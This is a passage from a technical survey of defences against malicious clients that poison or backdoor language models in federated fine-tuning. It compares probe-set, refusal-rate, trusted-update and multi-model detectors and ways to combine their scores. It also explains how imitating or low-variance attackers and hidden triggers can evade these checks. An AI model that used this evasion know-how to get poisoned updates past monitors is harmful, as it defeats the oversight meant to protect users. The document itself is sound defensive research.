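ℓ(w) = −(1/N) Σ log P_w(correct token), summed over all N tokens in the M texts

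The server can score a client by ℓ(wᵢ) − ℓ(wₜ), the change from the shared model. Subtracting ℓ(wₜ) makes scores from different rounds easier to compare. It does not change the ranking of clients within a round, because ℓ(wₜ) is the same for all of them.

An honest client can also return a model with a high loss on the probe set. For example, a client that trains on legal contracts may return a model that is worse at casual conversation, and it will look harmful if the probe set contains only conversation. The probe texts should therefore cover what the clients are training for, but the server cannot check this because it cannot see their data.

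Dou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Malicious Clients Detection in Federated Learning*, try to avoid this problem by having the server create its own test data. Their method, SafeFL, saves the shared model after each of the early rounds, then constructs artificial examples that would move a model from one saved state towards a later one. To keep malicious clients from shaping those states, the server groups the early models by similarity and merges only the largest group. This step again assumes that most clients are honest, and it does so in the early rounds, when the server has the least information about them.

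SafeFL has two versions, which use the same losses to flag clients in different ways. One flags every client whose loss is at or above the median, which means about half of all clients, even when none is malicious. With 20 malicious clients among 100, it would flag at least 30 of the 80 honest ones. The other version groups clients by their losses and treats outliers as malicious, so it can flag fewer. Dou and colleagues report that SafeFL outperformed ten other defences against eleven attacks, but they tested it on image classifiers. Transferring the method to language models would take further work, because the server can gradually adjust the continuous numbers that make up an image, but text is made of separate tokens.

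### Refusals and harmful answers

A model can lose its safety training while its average loss on ordinary text stays normal. Conversation scores also stayed normal in Tao and colleagues' experiments when this happened. To detect this kind of attack, the server needs prompts that test safety directly. It can give each returned model a fixed set of harmful requests and record how often the model refuses and how often it gives a harmful answer. These rates need not add up to 100 per cent, because a model can also give a vague or irrelevant reply. The server should include harmless requests too, because a model that refuses everything would otherwise get a perfect score.

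Small changes are hard to measure this way. If a model refuses 85 per cent of all harmful requests of a given kind, its measured rate on a random sample of 100 will typically be off by 3.6 percentage points. With 1,000 requests, the typical error is 1.1 points. Testing every client's model on the same prompts removes part of the error from comparisons between clients. The server could also compare the probabilities that a model assigns to a prepared refusal and a prepared compliant answer, which would reveal changes too small to alter the model's reply.

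Honest clients will also differ on these rates. Without malicious clients, Tao and colleagues' Llama model had a Rule score six to eight points lower after training on WildChat than after training on LMSYS-Chat. A threshold set for one of these datasets could flag honest clients that train on the other.

The measured safety rate also depends on the judge, since MD-Judge rated far fewer of Llama's answers as safe than pattern matching did. Tao and colleagues' safety scores are for the merged model after 100 rounds, so they do not show how much ten training steps by one malicious client would change the rates. A detector has to notice that change before merging.

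### Agreement with an update trained on trusted data

The server can also use trusted data for training instead of testing. Cao, Fang and colleagues (2020), in *FLTrust*, have the server train its own copy of the shared model on a small, clean dataset, which gives a reference update Δ₀. The score of client i is:

TSᵢ = max(0, cos(Δᵢ, Δ₀))

The server rescales every client's update to the length of Δ₀ and averages the results, weighted by the scores. If three clients have cosine similarities of 0.6, 0.2 and −0.3, their weights are 75, 25 and 0 per cent. Rescaling stops a client from gaining influence by sending a long update, but it also lengthens short updates.

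This still measures parameters, but the reference no longer comes from the other clients, so it stays the same even if malicious clients outnumber honest ones. On the MNIST dataset of handwritten digits, FLTrust's error rate was 4 per cent when 60 per cent of clients were malicious and had tailored their attack to FLTrust. Plain averaging had the same error rate with no attack. The trusted set had fewer than 100 examples.

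FLTrust did less well in later tests by Wang and colleagues. Under the attack that mimics normal clients, it ended with 64.5 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 24 per cent on EMNIST, a larger collection of handwritten characters. AdaAggRL reached 75.31 and 87.86 per cent.

FLTrust works only if the trusted data resemble the clients' data closely enough. Cao and colleagues mention that Google had employees type on its phone keyboard to create such a dataset for next-word prediction. A federation with many languages or specialities would need a broader dataset. An honest client whose language is missing from the server's data might return an update nearly perpendicular to Δ₀ and receive almost no weight.

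Trusted data can also be clean but badly chosen. Ye and colleagues explain that ordinary and harmful instruction data teach a model similar habits. A reference trained only on ordinary conversations could therefore give a harmful update a positive score. Adding harmful requests paired with refusals to the trusted data might lower the scores of such updates, but Cao and colleagues tested only on five image datasets and one dataset of movement recordings from phones, so their results don't show whether it would.

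### Why a probe set misses a backdoor it has no trigger for

A probe set measures behaviour only on the inputs it contains. If none of them includes the trigger, a backdoored model's loss and refusal rate can match those of a clean model. Adding more probes without the trigger makes these measurements more precise but doesn't help the server find the trigger.

Guessing triggers is not practical, because a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens allows about 2 × 10¹⁵ three-token sequences. Even if one of 1,000 probe texts contained the trigger and its loss rose by 5, the average loss would rise by only 0.005. The server should therefore examine the loss on each text as well as the average.

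Hallaji, Razavi-Far and Saif (2025), in *FedNIA*, do without a test set and feed random noise to each client's model. Their server records the activations, the signals inside the model's layers, and passes them to an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress and reconstruct normal patterns. A high reconstruction error suggests an abnormal update. For small updates, Hallaji and colleagues approximate the squared change in average activations by:

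ΔᵢᵀJᵀJΔᵢ

Here J measures how strongly each activation responds to each parameter. The formula gives more weight to parameter changes that affect the activations, so a large change with little effect on them gets little weight. A change that doesn't alter the activations on the test inputs gets no weight, whatever its effect on other inputs. This matters for backdoors, which Hallaji and colleagues note ideally affect only inputs with the trigger.

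Behavioural views can still detect a backdoor through its side effects. Training on triggered examples may also change the model's answers to inputs without the trigger, and an attacker that enlarges its update to outweigh those of other clients enlarges these changes too. A detector that finds a backdoor without testing its trigger is probably detecting these side effects, which an attacker can try to reduce.

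### Multi-Model Rotation

Multi-Model Rotation compares shared models instead of individual clients. Behfar and Mortier designed it for small language models such as DistilGPT-2, trained on phones and other devices that are often unavailable. The server keeps several models that start from the same parameters. Each round, it picks a random group of clients for each model, allowing some overlap between groups, and merges each group's updates only into that group's model.

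At regular intervals the server compares every pair of models in two ways. The parameter divergence between models i and j, with parameters θᵢ and θⱼ, is:

Dᵢⱼ = ‖θᵢ − θⱼ‖₂² / [½ (‖θᵢ‖₂² + ‖θⱼ‖₂²)]

The loss divergence is the average absolute difference between two models' losses on the same probe texts. Model i's score is a weighted sum of the two measures, averaged over all the other models. The server flags unusually large distances and any model whose probe loss suddenly rises above its recent average.

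Flagging a model narrows the suspects to the group of clients that trained it. Suppose 20 clients take part in a round with three models, and about seven clients train each one. If one of the seven caused the flag, the other six are wrongly under suspicion. Clients that trained more than one model help narrow the list, as do later rounds in which the suspects appear in different groups. When clients participate rarely, it therefore takes longer to find the responsible one, even if it takes no longer to detect a suspicious model.

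Behfar and Mortier flag a distance that exceeds the mean of the round's distances by some multiple of their standard deviation. This threshold can miss an obvious outlier when there are few models. If one of three models moves far away from the other two, which are identical, two of the three pairwise distances are large and one is zero. The large ones lie only 0.71 standard deviations above the mean. With one outlier and four identical models, the figure is 1.22, so a conventional multiple of two or three would flag neither case.

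#### When divergence rises

Behfar and Mortier support the method with a theorem about two models after one round. It assumes that honest updates vary randomly around a common average, and that malicious updates vary around the same average plus a fixed bias b. If a share p of clients is malicious and each model merges n randomly drawn updates, the expected squared distance is:

E‖θ₁ − θ₂‖₂² = (2η² / n) [p(1 − p)‖b‖₂² + p Vₘ + (1 − p) Vₕ]

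Here η is the step size, and Vₘ and Vₕ are the total variances of malicious and honest updates. The bias term arises because random drawing gives the two models different shares of malicious clients. If both drew the same share, the bias would move them equally and would not affect the distance between them.

The introduction to the paper presents this as proof that poisoning necessarily increases divergence. The formula does not support that, and the appendix says so. With no malicious clients, the bracket contains only Vₕ. Poisoning raises it only if:

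(1 − p)‖b‖₂² > Vₕ − Vₘ

When malicious updates vary less than honest ones, the lower variance can cancel the bias term or outweigh it. Take p = 0.2, ‖b‖₂² = 25 and Vₕ = 100:

| Variance of malicious updates, Vₘ | Bias term | Whole bracket | Change from no attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4 | 104 | +4% |
| 80 | 4 | 100 | None |
| 10 | 4 | 86 | −14% |

In the last row, the attack makes the models more alike. An even smaller difference in variance can cancel the effect of the deviation when the update is large and the deviation is small. In the earlier example, a LoRA update has 3.41 million parameters, and malicious clients deviate by three standard deviations in 1,000 of them. With equal variances and p = 0.2, the expected divergence rises by 0.04 per cent. That rise disappears if the variance of malicious updates is 0.2 per cent lower than that of honest ones.

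Malicious clients that send near-copies of one update have a low Vₘ, so they can evade this view. The view that measures similarity between clients should detect these near-copies, so it complements this one.

The theorem leaves out two features of real federations. Honest clients with non-IID data have different average updates, so their differences persist from round to round. Overlapping groups share some updates, which makes their models more similar.

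#### Detection results

Behfar and Mortier simulated 100 clients and measured detection by AUC, the probability that a detector ranks a random malicious case above a random honest one (0.5 is chance). With three models and a backdoor attack, Multi-Model Rotation scored about 0.75 to 0.9 when clients took part in 20 per cent of rounds, 0.7 to 0.75 at 50 per cent and about 0.9 at full participation. Flanders settled near 0.55 at 20 per cent participation and did not improve significantly at 50 per cent, so rare participation is unlikely to be the main reason it did poorly. The way Behfar and Mortier adapted Flanders may matter more, because they compressed every update to 128 numbers and filled the gaps in the record.

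Multi-Model Rotation also raised its first alarm almost immediately, while Flanders typically took one to three rounds at the lowest participation level. These delays mean little without the false positive rate, because a detector that always raises an alarm has no delay.

In a separate comparison, performance varied with the kind of attack. AUC was about 0.65 to 0.7 for backdoors. It peaked at 0.8 for enlarged updates and fell to between 0.5 and 0.6. It was 0.3 to 0.45 for slow drift, a small bias repeated every round. An AUC below 0.5 means the detector tended to rank honest cases as more suspicious than malicious ones. Slow drift is also the attack that most resembles patient imitation.

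Results were uneven when only 5 per cent of clients were malicious and each took part in 20 per cent of rounds. The table gives the divergence that Behfar and Mortier recorded over three runs of each setting.

| Attack | Two models | Three models | Five models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow drift | 0.60, one brief spike | 82.52 and 99.47, two models quarantined in one run | 2.94 to 4.26, in two runs |
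| Enlarged updates | 5.90 to 20.7, intermittent alerts | 0.038, below the threshold | 3.82, in one run |
| Backdoor | 3.35 to 4.84, repeated alerts but no isolation | 0.35 to 0.59, minor spikes but no isolation | 16.53 to 16.85, in one run |

Adding models did not steadily improve detection. On average, only one malicious client took part per round, and about a third of rounds had none, so chance played a large part. The scale of Dᵢⱼ is also unclear, because it cannot exceed 4 under the formula above, so the larger values must come from some other calculation.

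The training data were artificial. Each client received a random selection of short sentence openings, such as the start of a fairy tale or a recipe, and malicious clients added one of a few fixed trigger phrases. Behfar and Mortier argue that the text's content does not matter because the detectors use only the geometry of the updates. But that geometry depends on how much honest updates differ, and a small pool of sentence openings probably produces less variation than real private text. They leave attackers who adapt to the detector for future work. The results show that comparing models can reveal some simple attacks on small language models, but they do not show that this works against a mimicking attacker in a realistic federation.

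### What each view needs

The table lists the parameter views and those introduced in this section. Every view also requires access to individual updates, except the comparison between models, which needs only a separate sum of updates for each group. The last column is based on how the views work, because few experiments have measured which ones fail together.

| View | What it needs | Views likely to fail with it, and when |
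|---|---|---|
| Length | Comparable amounts of local training | Euclidean distance, if only the direction is unusual |
| Euclidean distance to the centre | An honest majority in the round | Length and cosine similarity, which determine it |
| Manhattan distance to the centre | An honest majority in the round | All other views that use the centre, if malicious clients move it |
| Cosine similarity to the centre | An honest majority in the round | Sign agreement, if an update follows the centre closely |
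| Sign agreement | An honest majority in the round | Cosine similarity, for the same reason |
| Layer share | Updates separated by layer | Cosine similarity, if an update only changes in length |
| Similarity between clients | At least two related malicious clients in a round | History views, if malicious clients rarely take part |
| Normalisation-layer signature | Trainable normalisation layers and an honest majority overall | Views that use the centre, if most clients are malicious |
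| Learned first-layer probe | Labelled attacks and fixed LoRA starting values | Safety prompts, if both cover the same kinds of harm |
| Predicted next update | Stable identities and frequent participation | Stability of inferred data, if a client is malicious from the start |
| Stability of inferred data | Stable identities, repeated participation and updates that reveal the data | Predicted next update, for the same reason |
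| Loss on a probe set | Texts that cover the clients' tasks | Safety prompts and loss divergence, if a backdoor's trigger is missing |
| Refusal and harmful-answer rates | Safety prompts, harmless prompts and a reliable judge | Loss on a probe set, if a backdoor's trigger is missing |
| Activations on noise | An honest majority and a trained autoencoder | Loss on a probe set, if only the trigger changes behaviour |
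| Agreement with a trusted update | Clean data similar to the clients' data | Loss on a probe set, if both rely on the same unsuitable data |
| Divergence between models | Several models and enough clients for each | Loss on a probe set for backdoors, and history views for tracing clients that rarely return |

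## Combining the measurements into one decision

By the end of a round, the server may hold five or ten numbers for each client, in different units. An update might have a length of 0.8 and a Manhattan distance of 900 from the centre, while the returned model refuses 94 per cent of harmful requests. To reach one decision, the server puts the numbers on a common scale, adjusts for views that measure nearly the same thing, combines the numbers, and compares the result with a cut-off.

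### Putting views on one scale

A common scaling uses the median and the MAD, as *FedLNS* does, with one extra constant:

zᵢᵥ = (xᵢᵥ − mᵥ) / (1.4826 dᵥ)

Here xᵢᵥ is client i's measurement on view v, and mᵥ and dᵥ are the median and the MAD of that view over the clients in the round. For normally distributed values, 1.4826 times the MAD equals the standard deviation, so a score of 2 means about two standard deviations from the median on every view. Two recent detectors for image classifiers use this formula. *Data-Efficient Unlearning-Based Backdoor Detection in Federated Learning* (Kim, Cai and colleagues, 2026) applies it to how quickly a returned model gets worse when the server deliberately trains it to fail. *Backdoors Leave Structural Traces* (Subramanian, Khan and Islam, 2026) applies it to 22 measurements of each update.

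If four of 20 clients move away from the rest together, their score levels off at 2.5 when it is calculated with the standard deviation, but keeps rising when it is calculated with the median absolute deviation (MAD). *Detecting Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning via Direction Alignment Inspection* (Xu, Zhang and Hu, 2025) combines the median with the standard deviation, so its detector needs fairly low cut-offs.

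The MAD falls to zero when more than half the clients share one value, which can easily happen with refusal rates. If 12 of 20 models refuse all 50 test requests, the formula divides by zero. Kim and colleagues switch to the standard deviation in such cases, while Subramanian and colleagues ignore the measurement for that round. Ignoring it would be a mistake in this example, because a model that refused only five requests would get no score for its refusal rate.

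A high loss and a low refusal rate are both suspicious, so the server should reverse the sign of one of them before adding the scores. In other views, such as similarity between clients, both very high and very low values are suspicious.

Rescaling the scores in every round keeps them comparable as training proceeds. *Defending Against Backdoor Attacks via Alignment Checking in Model-Contrastive Federated Learning* (2026) explains that the range of scores varies so much between rounds that a fixed limit on the unscaled values may fail to exclude any client. But because scaled scores are relative, they don't change if every client's loss rises by the same amount, so the server should keep the raw values as well.

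### Allowing for correlation

Suppose the server measures each update's Euclidean and Manhattan distances from the centre. Honest clients that train for longer tend to score higher on both, so assume the two scores have a correlation of 0.8 among honest clients. One client scores (2, 2) and another (2, −2). A cut-off of 3 on each score flags neither client.

The client at (2, 2) has moved further than most, but the client at (2, −2) is stranger because its Euclidean distance is high while its Manhattan distance is low. That combination suggests a large change in a few parameters, and it is rare among honest clients if the two distances normally rise together.

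The Mahalanobis distance takes this into account. It is D = √(zᵀR⁻¹z), where z is the list of a client's scores and R is the matrix of correlations between views. For two views with correlation ρ, it becomes:

D² = (z₁² − 2ρz₁z₂ + z₂²) / (1 − ρ²)

With ρ = 0.8, the denominator is 1 − 0.64 = 0.36, and the two clients get:

- (2, 2): D² = (4 − 6.4 + 4) / 0.36 = 4.44, so D = 2.1
- (2, −2): D² = (4 + 6.4 + 4) / 0.36 = 40, so D = 6.3

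Without the correlation, both clients would get √8, or about 2.8. If honest scores follow a normal distribution, about 11 per cent of honest clients lie at least as far out as the first client, but only about two in a billion lie at least as far out as the second.

The adjustment also makes some deviations look more ordinary. An imitator that raises both scores together gets a distance of 2.1 instead of 2.8. When two views are near-duplicates, the adjustment can instead make ordinary clients look anomalous. With a correlation of 0.99, a client with unremarkable scores of 0.5 and −0.5 gets a distance of 7.1. A small error in the estimated correlation could then flag many honest clients, so dropping one of the two views is safer.

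The correlation also has to describe honest clients. Suppose a fifth of the clients in a round are malicious, with scores centred on (2, −2) and the same spread as honest ones. If the server estimates the mean and covariance from everyone in the round, the malicious scores shift both estimates. The estimated correlation falls from 0.8 to about 0.1, and the distance of a client at (2, −2) falls from 6.3 to 1.9, which makes the malicious clients harder to detect.

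### Five decision rules

In the table, c is the cut-off and aᵥ is the weight of view v. The first two rules can use |zᵥ| instead of zᵥ for views where both very high and very low values are suspicious.

| Rule | Flags a client if |
|---|---|
| Any view | At least one zᵥ exceeds c |
| k-of-n vote | At least k of the n scores exceed c |
| Weighted sum | Σ aᵥzᵥ exceeds c |
| Correlation-adjusted distance | √(zᵀR⁻¹z) exceeds c |
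| Trained classifier | Its estimated probability of malice exceeds c |

#### Votes

If five independent views each flag 2 per cent of honest clients and 30 per cent of imitators, the "any view" rule flags 1 − 0.98⁵ = 9.6 per cent of honest clients and 1 − 0.7⁵ = 83 per cent of imitators. Requiring at least two flags lowers the figure for honest clients to 0.4 per cent, because 5 × 0.02 × 0.98⁴ = 9.2 per cent of them receive exactly one flag.

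| Rule | Honest clients flagged | Imitators flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Any of five independent views | 9.6% | 83% |
| Two of five independent views | 0.4% | 47% |
| Three of five independent views | 0.008% | 16% |
| Any of these rules, views perfectly correlated | 2% | 30% |

If the five views are perfectly correlated, they all flag the same clients, so four of them add nothing. Real views fall between independence and perfect correlation, so the number of views is a poor guide to how much a vote will help.

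FedMAST, a detector built by Subramanian and colleagues, shows how much views can overlap. It derives three scores from its 22 measurements. One compares clients within the round, one examines pairs of measurements, and one compares clients with earlier rounds. FedMAST normally rejects a client when two of the three scores exceed their limits. Against three attacks, each score flagged at least 99.5 per cent of malicious updates. Against another, each flagged at most 1.8 per cent. When scores agree this closely, voting among them adds little detection. In a different attack, however, removing the pair score lowered the share of malicious updates rejected from 99 to 92 per cent.

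A separate view, which tracks gradual change in the singular values of a client's updates, flagged 89 per cent of the malicious updates that the three scores had missed almost entirely. FedMAST lets this view reject a client on its own. When Subramanian and colleagues put it into the common pool of measurements instead, the share of malicious updates rejected fell from 99.67 to 23.87 per cent. The pool ignores the direction of a change, and it still takes two votes to reject a client. A view that measures something different may therefore work better if it can flag clients on its own.

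The pair score, √(z₁² + z₂²), doesn't adjust for correlation. It is 2.8 for both (2, 2) and (2, −2), although Subramanian and colleagues describe it as a test of whether two measurements fit together. FedMAST also rejected between 4 and 24 per cent of honest updates, depending on the attack. All of these results come from a small image classifier with about 270,000 parameters.

Xu and colleagues' detector, AlignIns, applies the "any view" rule. It measures how closely an update's direction matches that of the shared model, and how often the signs of its largest changes match the majority of clients. The server keeps a client only if both scores are within their limits. When Kim and colleagues retested AlignIns on an image classifier, four of six backdoor attacks succeeded on less than 1 per cent of triggered images. The other two averaged about 34 per cent with a standard deviation of 47,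 which is what one complete failure in three runs would produce.

#### Comparing rules at the same false positive rate

The vote example uses the same cut-off on each view, so the rules flag different shares of honest clients. The comparison is fairer if every rule flags 2 per cent of honest clients. With five independent views and normally distributed honest scores, the imitator from the vote example lies 1.53 standard deviations from the honest mean on every view. A different malicious client might lie 4 standard deviations from the mean on one view and look ordinary on the other four.

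| Rule | Imitator slightly off on all five views | Client far off on one view |
|---|---|---|
| Any view | 51% | 91% |
| Two of five | 73% | 17% |
| Equally weighted sum | 91% | 40% |
| Adjusted distance | 63% | 81% |

No rule is best against both the client that is far off on one view and the imitator. The sum adds up small deviations that wouldn't stand out on any single view, but it dilutes one large deviation with four ordinary scores. The vote of two mostly misses a client that is far off on only one view. The adjusted distance is second best against that client and third against the imitator, so it is a reasonable compromise when the operator doesn't know which to expect.

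The server can also run two rules side by side, with a stricter cut-off for each. *Defending the Edge* (2025) combines two measurements in a weighted sum and uses a separate MAD test to catch enlarged updates.

#### Sums and trained classifiers

A weighted sum is easy to explain to an operator, but a good score on one view can offset a bad score on another. The client at (2, −2) has a sum of zero and looks normal. Setting negative scores to zero before adding prevents this, but if low values are also suspicious in some view, they then need a separate score.

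Correlation affects sums as well. A cut-off of 2.9 on the sum of two views flags 2 per cent of honest clients if the views are independent, but 6.3 per cent if their correlation is 0.8, because the scores then tend to be high together. The server should therefore set the cut-off from the spread of the sum itself.

A trained classifier learns the weights from examples. The probe that Tao and colleagues trained on LoRA updates is a logistic regression, and the same model could take view scores as its input:

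p = σ(a₁z₁ + … + a₅z₅ + b)

This method needs only six learned numbers, so it should require fewer labelled examples than a probe that reads the parameters directly. Because it is a weighted sum, it can't use the correlation between views to separate (2, 2) from (2, −2) unless it also receives products such as z₁z₂. A larger problem is that its weights depend on which views exposed the attacks in its training data. If those attacks were crude, the weights may favour the measurements that an imitator keeps normal. AdaAggRL, which also learns its weights, held up against a mimicking attack, but only on image classifiers.

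### Two early designs: Multi-Metrics and MESAS

#### Multi-Metrics

Huang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-metrics adaptively identifies backdoors in Federated learning*, proposed an early form of the correlation-adjusted rule. Their server measures the Manhattan and Euclidean distances between each returned model and the shared model, and the cosine similarity between the two models. For each measurement, it adds up the client's absolute differences from all other clients in the round. This gives a list x′ᵢ of three numbers, which the server turns into one score:

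δᵢ = √(x′ᵢᵀ Σ⁻¹ x′ᵢ)

Σ is the covariance matrix of these lists over the clients in the round. Multiplying by its inverse, a step known as whitening, puts the three numbers on one scale and accounts for their correlation. Huang and colleagues call the weights dynamic because the server recalculates Σ every round. The server then removes the highest-scoring clients, a fixed share of the total, and averages the updates from the rest.

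In Huang and colleagues' tests on small photographs, both the choice of measurements and the whitening mattered. Without a defence, the hardest of four backdoor attacks succeeded on 55 per cent of its target images. No single measurement brought this below 54 per cent. Manhattan distance and cosine similarity together reduced it to 6.63 per cent, and all three measurements reduced it to 3.06 per cent. When they divided each measurement by its maximum instead of whitening, the attack succeeded on 62 per cent. They also tested one language task, classifying the sentiment of tweets with an older kind of network, where the defence reduced backdoor success from 89.17 to 5.83 per cent.

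However, the whitening does not fully adjust for correlation, because taking absolute differences discards the sign of each deviation before the server computes Σ. If honest measurements are spread evenly around their median, clients at (2, 2) and (2, −2) get the same differences and so the same score. The server also estimates Σ from all clients in the round, including malicious ones.

Multi-Metrics did not repeat its good results in Kim and colleagues' test, which used a harder image dataset and clients with much more varied data. Six backdoor attacks succeeded on an average of 94.45 per cent of triggered images under Multi-Metrics, compared with 99.32 per cent under plain averaging. The defence also lowered accuracy on normal images from 53 to 33 per cent, so it was probably removing useful updates from honest clients while keeping malicious ones.

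Cosine similarity between whole models would need care in fine-tuning. If each client's update is 1 per cent as long as the model's parameter vector, every client's similarity is at least 0.99995, which rounds to 1 in 16-bit precision. Comparing the updates with one another avoids this problem.

#### MESAS

MESAS, short for Metric-Cascades, keeps its measurements separate. Krauß and Dmitrienko (2023), in *Avoid Adversarial Adaption in Federated Learning by Multi-Metric Investigations*, chose six and list them in this order:

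| Order | Metric | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | COS | Cosine distance between the returned and shared models |
| 2 | EUCL | Euclidean distance between them |
| 3 | COUNT | Number of parameters that increased |
| 4 | VAR | Variance of the returned model's parameters |
| 5 | MIN | Smallest change that is not zero |
| 6 | MAX | Largest change |

The server computes each metric for the whole model and for every layer. It then finds the median across clients and compares how far the values above and below it are from the median. Among honest clients, the two sets of distances should be similar. A t-test compares their means, Levene's test compares their variances, and a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares their whole distributions. A fourth check identifies values more than three standard deviations from the average.

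If a test finds a significant difference, the server divides that metric's values into two clusters and marks the clients in the smaller one. After examining all six metrics, it removes every marked client and repeats the process with the rest until no test finds a significant difference. MESAS therefore applies the "any view" rule in each pass. The order of the metrics does not affect the result of a pass, because the server removes clients only at the end of it.

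Repeated testing can flag honest clients by chance. Krauß and Dmitrienko set the significance level at 0.0001 for IID data and raise it to 0.03 when clients' data differ most. Running three tests on each of six whole-model metrics gives 18 tests. If they were independent, at least one would give a false alarm in 42 per cent of rounds with only honest clients at the 0.03 level. Correlation between the tests lowers this figure, but testing every layer raises it.

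The repeated removal can also exclude too many honest clients. In one image test with 11 honest and nine malicious clients, MESAS removed all the malicious clients but also nine of the honest ones. Krauß and Dmitrienko attribute this to a single unusual honest client in a round where nearly half the clients were malicious. The final model was clean, but that round used updates from only two clients.

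In most of the image tests, MESAS removed the backdoor with few errors, including against attackers that adapted to several metrics at once. The only language experiment used DistilBERT on film-review sentiment, and MESAS classified every client correctly. DistilBERT assigned one of two labels to each sentence there, which is a much simpler task than generating open-ended answers, as a fine-tuned chatbot does.

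### STAR-FL: joining a spatial and a temporal view

The more recent *STAR-FL* (Tabassum and Wu, 2026) compares each client both with the other clients in the round and with its own past, two kinds of evidence that Multi-Metrics and MESAS do not combine.

The spatial analysis takes the update to the model's last layer and reduces it to two numbers with principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which the updates differ most. The server then divides the clients into two clusters and treats the more uniform one as malicious, because attackers with a shared goal tend to send similar updates. The temporal analysis keeps a moving average of each client's updates:

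Rᵢ,ₜ = βRᵢ,ₜ₋₁ + (1 − β)Δᵢ,ₜ

The server measures the cosine similarity between Rᵢ,ₜ and the current update Δᵢ,ₜ. It then uses a smoothed histogram of these similarities to divide the clients into two groups, and flags the smaller one.

As the formula is written, the server compares each update with a moving average that already includes it, which raises every similarity. If β is 0.5 and a client sends an update at right angles to its past average and of the same length, the similarity should be 0, but the formula gives 0.71. Comparing the update with the previous average, Rᵢ,ₜ₋₁, would avoid this.

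Tabassum and Wu describe the final decision inconsistently. Their text removes clients that both analyses flag, while their algorithm keeps only clients that both analyses consider honest, so one flag is enough for removal. If two independent views each flag 30 per cent of imitators and 2 per cent of honest clients, as in the earlier example, requiring both flags would remove 9 per cent of imitators and 0.04 per cent of honest clients. Requiring only one would remove 51 per cent of imitators and 4 per cent of honest clients. The difference could be larger in STAR-FL, because the spatial analysis for IID data always labels one of its two clusters malicious. If one flag were enough, the server would remove a whole cluster of honest clients in every round without an attack.

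The experiments don't show a clear benefit from joining the views. Tabassum and Wu trained image classifiers with 20 clients, two of them malicious, and measured how often the backdoor succeeded:

| Dataset | Spatial only | Temporal only | Both views |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 2.00% | 1.90% | 2.60% |
| CIFAR-10 | 4.60% | 6.50% | 4.20% |

The joint version did worst on pictures of clothing and best on the small photographs in CIFAR-10, but it differed from the nearest single view by less than a percentage point in both cases. On CIFAR-10, it also reduced accuracy on clean images of the attacked class to 63.80 per cent, from 69.20 per cent with the spatial view. A merging rule that reverses parameter changes on which clients disagree kept backdoor success at 1.30 and 4.70 per cent without using either view. These attacks were so easy to stop that the results don't show whether the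 two views work better together.

### When a round has too few clients

All of these calculations need enough clients to show what is normal, but Tao and colleagues' simulated federation had only three in each round. With so few, even the scaling is unreliable, because the MAD of three values is the distance from the middle one to its nearer neighbour, which can be tiny by chance. If all three clients are honest and their scores follow a normal distribution, one of them will have a scaled score above 3 in about a third of rounds.

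Correlations are no better, since two unrelated views will show a correlation stronger than 0.8, positive or negative, in 41 per cent of three-client rounds. With five views, the server cannot calculate the adjusted distance, because three clients differ from their average in at most two independent directions and the five-by-five covariance matrix therefore has no inverse. The server needs at least one more client than it has views, which is why Huang and colleagues require more than three clients for their three measurements.

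Even six clients are too few for five views. The covariance matrix then has an inverse, but every client gets the same distance from the round's average, 2.04, whatever it sent. When the mean and covariance are computed from all n clients in a round, no client's distance can exceed (n − 1)/√n. A distance of 6.3, like that of the client at (2, −2), therefore requires at least 42 clients. MESAS's three-standard-deviation check has a similar limit and can't flag anyone in a round of ten or fewer clients.

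#### Pooling scores over rounds

The server can instead compare new clients with measurements from earlier rounds. *GShield* (2025) uses the mean and variance of trusted clients' similarity scores, collected over several rounds, as a baseline. Because a new update is not part of its own baseline, its distance from that baseline is no longer limited. Twenty rounds of three clients provide 60 sets of scores, enough to estimate the 15 distinct values in a five-view covariance matrix. These sets carry less information than scores from 60 separate clients would, because the same ten clients in Tao and colleagues' federation each return several times.

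With so few clients per round, the server should pool raw measurements across rounds, since the scaled scores are already distorted. Raw measurements drift as training proceeds, so old rounds become misleading. FedMAST builds its own baseline from the latest 20 rounds.

The baseline can also absorb malicious updates that the server missed. FedMAST adds nothing from suspicious rounds, and from other rounds it adds updates only from accepted clients whose suspicion score is no higher than the median. This keeps out many doubtful updates but makes the baseline too narrow. On one normally distributed view, the half of honest clients closest to the mean has a standard deviation only 0.38 times that of the whole group. The server has to correct for this selection, or honest clients will look more extreme than they are.

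FedMAST also has no baseline when a new federation begins training. In one test, the attack began in the first round. FedMAST accepted malicious updates for two rounds, and the backdoor succeeded about 20 per cent of the time. FedMAST then rejected all 98 later malicious updates. For most of its other tests, Subramanian and colleagues gave it a 50-round history recorded without an attack, which a new federation would not have.

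#### Regularizing the covariance

The other remedy is to reduce the estimated correlations towards zero. If S is the estimated covariance matrix and diag(S) keeps only its diagonal, the server uses:

S_λ = (1 − λ)S + λ diag(S)

For any λ above 0, this matrix has an inverse as long as every view varies between clients. The cost is that the server loses some of its ability to recognize odd combinations, as the worked example shows:

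| λ | Correlation used | Distance of (2, 2) | Distance of (2, −2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8 | 2.1 | 6.3 |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 2.4 | 3.7 |
| 1 | 0 | 2.8 | 2.8 |

The server can start with λ near 1 and lower it as the pooled record grows. In the early rounds of a small federation, the server will have to judge the client at (2, −2) almost as if the two views were unrelated.

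## What several views deny an imitator and what they leave open

Each view and its cut-off define a region of accepted updates. If one flag is enough to remove a client, an update goes undetected only if it lies in the intersection of these regions. Adding a view can shrink the intersection, but this helps only if some of the newly excluded updates are harmful. Otherwise the new view adds false positives, and the attacker can still submit every harmful update that passed before.

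### What two limits allow together

Suppose the average honest update m has length 1, and harm lies in a single direction perpendicular to m. We can then describe an update by two numbers, its movement a along m and its movement h in the harmful direction. Its length is √(a² + h²), and its cosine similarity to m is a / √(a² + h²).

If the server checks only length, with a limit of 1.2, it accepts up to 1.2 of harm. If it checks only direction and requires a cosine similarity of at least 0.9, there is no upper bound on h, because cosine similarity ignores length. With both checks in place, the bound is:

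h ≤ 1.2 × √(1 − 0.9²) = 0.52

If 10 per cent of clients are malicious and all clients have equal weight, the merged model moves by up to 0.052 in the harmful direction each round. At that rate, the total movement is 1.05 after 20 rounds, slightly more than the length of one average honest update, and 5.2 after 100 rounds.

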